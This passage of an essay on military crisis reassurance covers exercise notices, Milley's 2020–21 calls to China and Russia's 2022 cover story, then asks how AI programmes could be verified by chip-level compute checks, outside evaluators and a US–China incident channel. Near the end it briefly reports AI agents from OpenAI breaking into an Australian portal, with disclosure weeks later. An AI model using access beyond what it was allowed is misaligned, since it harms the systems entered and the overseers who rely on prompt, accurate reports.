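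The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that exercises helped set off the crises of 1987 and 1990, while large Indian exercises in 2012 and 2015 caused concern but no crisis. The agreement may have helped prevent one, but four cases are too few to tell, and by 2012 both countries had tested nuclear weapons and were more careful with each other. The agreement did not stop Pakistan from secretly sending soldiers across the line of control at Kargil in 1999.

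### Milley's calls to Beijing

In October 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), American exercises in the South China Sea and President Trump's hostile language about China had added to this fear. On 30 October, four days before the presidential election, Milley called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, and told him that the United States was not going to attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable.

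Milley addressed the fear directly, whereas Perroots had reassured the Soviets in 1983 by doing nothing. *Peril* also reports that Milley promised to call Li before any American attack. When the book appeared, Republicans accused Milley of going behind the president's back, and Senator Marco Rubio demanded his dismissal. Trump denied ever having considered an attack on China and said that Milley's conduct would be treason if the story was true.

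Milley told the Senate that he had made the first call on the defence secretary's instructions, that the Chinese had asked for the second, and that other officials had listened to both. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack, and that he had been conveying the president's intent in the calls. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January, said he had not authorised the second call.

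The dispute over authority affects how much the calls could have reassured Li. The chairman advises the president but does not command forces, so if Li thought Milley was acting on his own, he learned what Milley wanted but little about what Trump intended. The promise of a warning was even weaker reassurance, since a president planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to let his chief military adviser reveal it. China's request for a second call suggests that Li found the first one useful, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether he believed what Milley told him.

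A government also cannot count on the other side to answer. China suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day.

### When the notice is a lie

Through the winter of 2021–22 Russia said its troops near Ukraine were on exercises and that it had no plan to invade. It sent thousands of troops to Belarus for joint manoeuvres and said they would go home when these ended on 20 February. The Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, was in force and required states to give notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. Russia said the Belarus exercise was below that threshold. On 15 February it announced that some units were returning to base. On 20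 February Belarus said the exercise would continue, and on 24 February Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

The American and British governments did not believe the cover story. They had other intelligence and published much of it. In late January American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved supplies of blood towards the border, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Blood supplies had also been on RYaN's list. The head of the French armed forces later said that French intelligence services had seen the same forces but thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm to be worthwhile.

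The rules were of some use. In mid-February Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the build-up, and Russia did not give one. A state with a harmless reason for its troop movements can usually explain them easily, so Russia's silence should have made an attack seem more likely. But governments that wanted to believe the build-up was only an exercise could ignore that sign too.

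### What inspectors can give away

A state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring also reveals each side's weaknesses to the other. If a state cannot safely allow the minimum monitoring its rival would accept, the two cannot reach an agreement, even though both would save money by disarming.

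Inspection can lower the strike threshold. In the earlier example, a country that would lose 100 by attacking wrongly and save only 10 by striking first had a threshold of 91 per cent. If its inspectors learn where the other state keeps its missiles and command posts, a first strike might save it 300, and the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The inspection may reassure the country this year, but in the next crisis it will still know where the command posts are.

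Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's officials complained in the 1990s that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, some of which the United States had bombed the previous month. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. They calculate that these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

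One way around the problem is to limit things a rival can count from a distance. The Stockholm negotiators included tanks in their threshold because, as a military man told the Los Angeles Times (1986), tanks are easier to count than men in satellite photographs. Keeping inspectors out of bases and vehicles protected the host, but it left the inspectors less able to tell an exercise from an attack.

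### Checking an AI programme

Inspecting an AI data centre would reveal little about where to aim a missile, because satellite images already show where the largest sites are. The owner would worry more about theft, because an inspector with enough access might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or learn how the laboratory trained it.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to limit this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the record accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could fill an undeclared building with them. The comparison could run on computers that both sides trusted, and the inspectors would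 learn only whether the owner had kept to the rules.

This would mostly answer the question of scale. Outsiders can estimate a site's total power, but not how much of it is used to train a model. Shavit's checks could remove much of that uncertainty at a declared site. They would miss a better algorithm that needed less computing, and any site whose chips were no longer tracked. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that states could eventually combine six largely separate methods, including monitoring devices attached to chips and programmes for whistleblowers, but that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

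Purpose is harder to verify. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. AI seems to meet both conditions. Inspectors would have to examine commercial firms closely to learn anything about military use, and would learn trade secrets in the process.

Outside evaluators placed inside the companies could say more about the stage a programme has reached, including its unreleased models. OpenAI's limited arrangement with Apollo Research is a start. But a foreign government gains nothing unless the findings reach it and it believes them. Beijing would have little reason to trust American evaluators whose access depends on an American company. It would trust a Chinese evaluator more, but no American laboratory working on cyber weapons would let one in.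 Evaluators from a third country might be acceptable to both sides, much as the Americans were to India and Pakistan in 1987.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The two are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A Chinese reader who did not know this might think Washington had announced talks about something much more dangerous.

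Neither text defined an incident. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the two governments were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The dialogue was also supposed to prevent misunderstandings.

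Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the Chinese account it quotes, which is vaguer, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. By early December, neither government was known to have published rules for the channel, such as what to report, how soon and to whom.

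A working channel could still be useful. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian portal in June, a prompt call from Washington would give Beijing a harmless explanation before it settled on a hostile one. But Washington can report only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising AI. If OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the White House, as it did to tell the Australians, Washington would have nothing to report while Beijing was deciding whom to blame.

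China would also have to believe what it was told on the call, since a government that had ordered the break-in would also say it was an accident. The company's logs would help, but they might reveal how its agents work, which is the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

| Measure | What it could tell a rival | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on computing use | Scale, at declared sites | Purpose, better algorithms, hidden sites |
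| Outside evaluators | Stage, including unreleased models | Purpose, and anything the company keeps from them |
| Incident channel | The claimed cause of one event | Whether the claim is true |
| Dialogue | Stated purpose | Whether the statement is true |

### Capability without purpose

The measures that produce checkable evidence are about capability, while any assurance about purpose rests on trust. An AI agreement reached soon would therefore probably make capability more visible than purpose. In some models of a race, better information makes the race more dangerous, and it can also make an attack more likely.

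Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a programme can produce a decisive weapon, and a 50 per cent chance that its owner would use such a weapon to dominate others. The rival puts the combined risk at 10 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which it would strike, so it waits. If the owner then lets evaluators inspect the programme, there is an 80 per cent chance that they find no such capability and the rival relaxes. There is a 20 per cent chance that they do find it, which raises the rival's estimate of the risk to 50 per cent and leads it to attack, although in half of these cases the owner meant no harm.

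If the rival's threshold were 5 per cent, the same openness would help a great deal, because without it the rival would attack every time. A rival usually has a lower threshold for joining a race than for bombing, so openness about capability may do more to prevent needless racing than to prevent attacks. Such openness does little for an owner whose programme really is ahead.

An owner in that position has to give evidence of its purpose, and promises are weak evidence. Nobody outside an army can see whether an officer weighs a computer's recommendation or approves it in two seconds, so the agreement Bessent described would be very hard to check. Steps that require a sacrifice are more persuasive, such as India and Pakistan's agreement not to point their exercises at each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to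 certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American companies lost customers because of those rules, so Chinese officials had reason to take them more seriously than anything Trump said in Shenzhen. The officials could reasonably conclude from the rules that Washington wanted to stay ahead, but could not learn from them what it would do with the lead.
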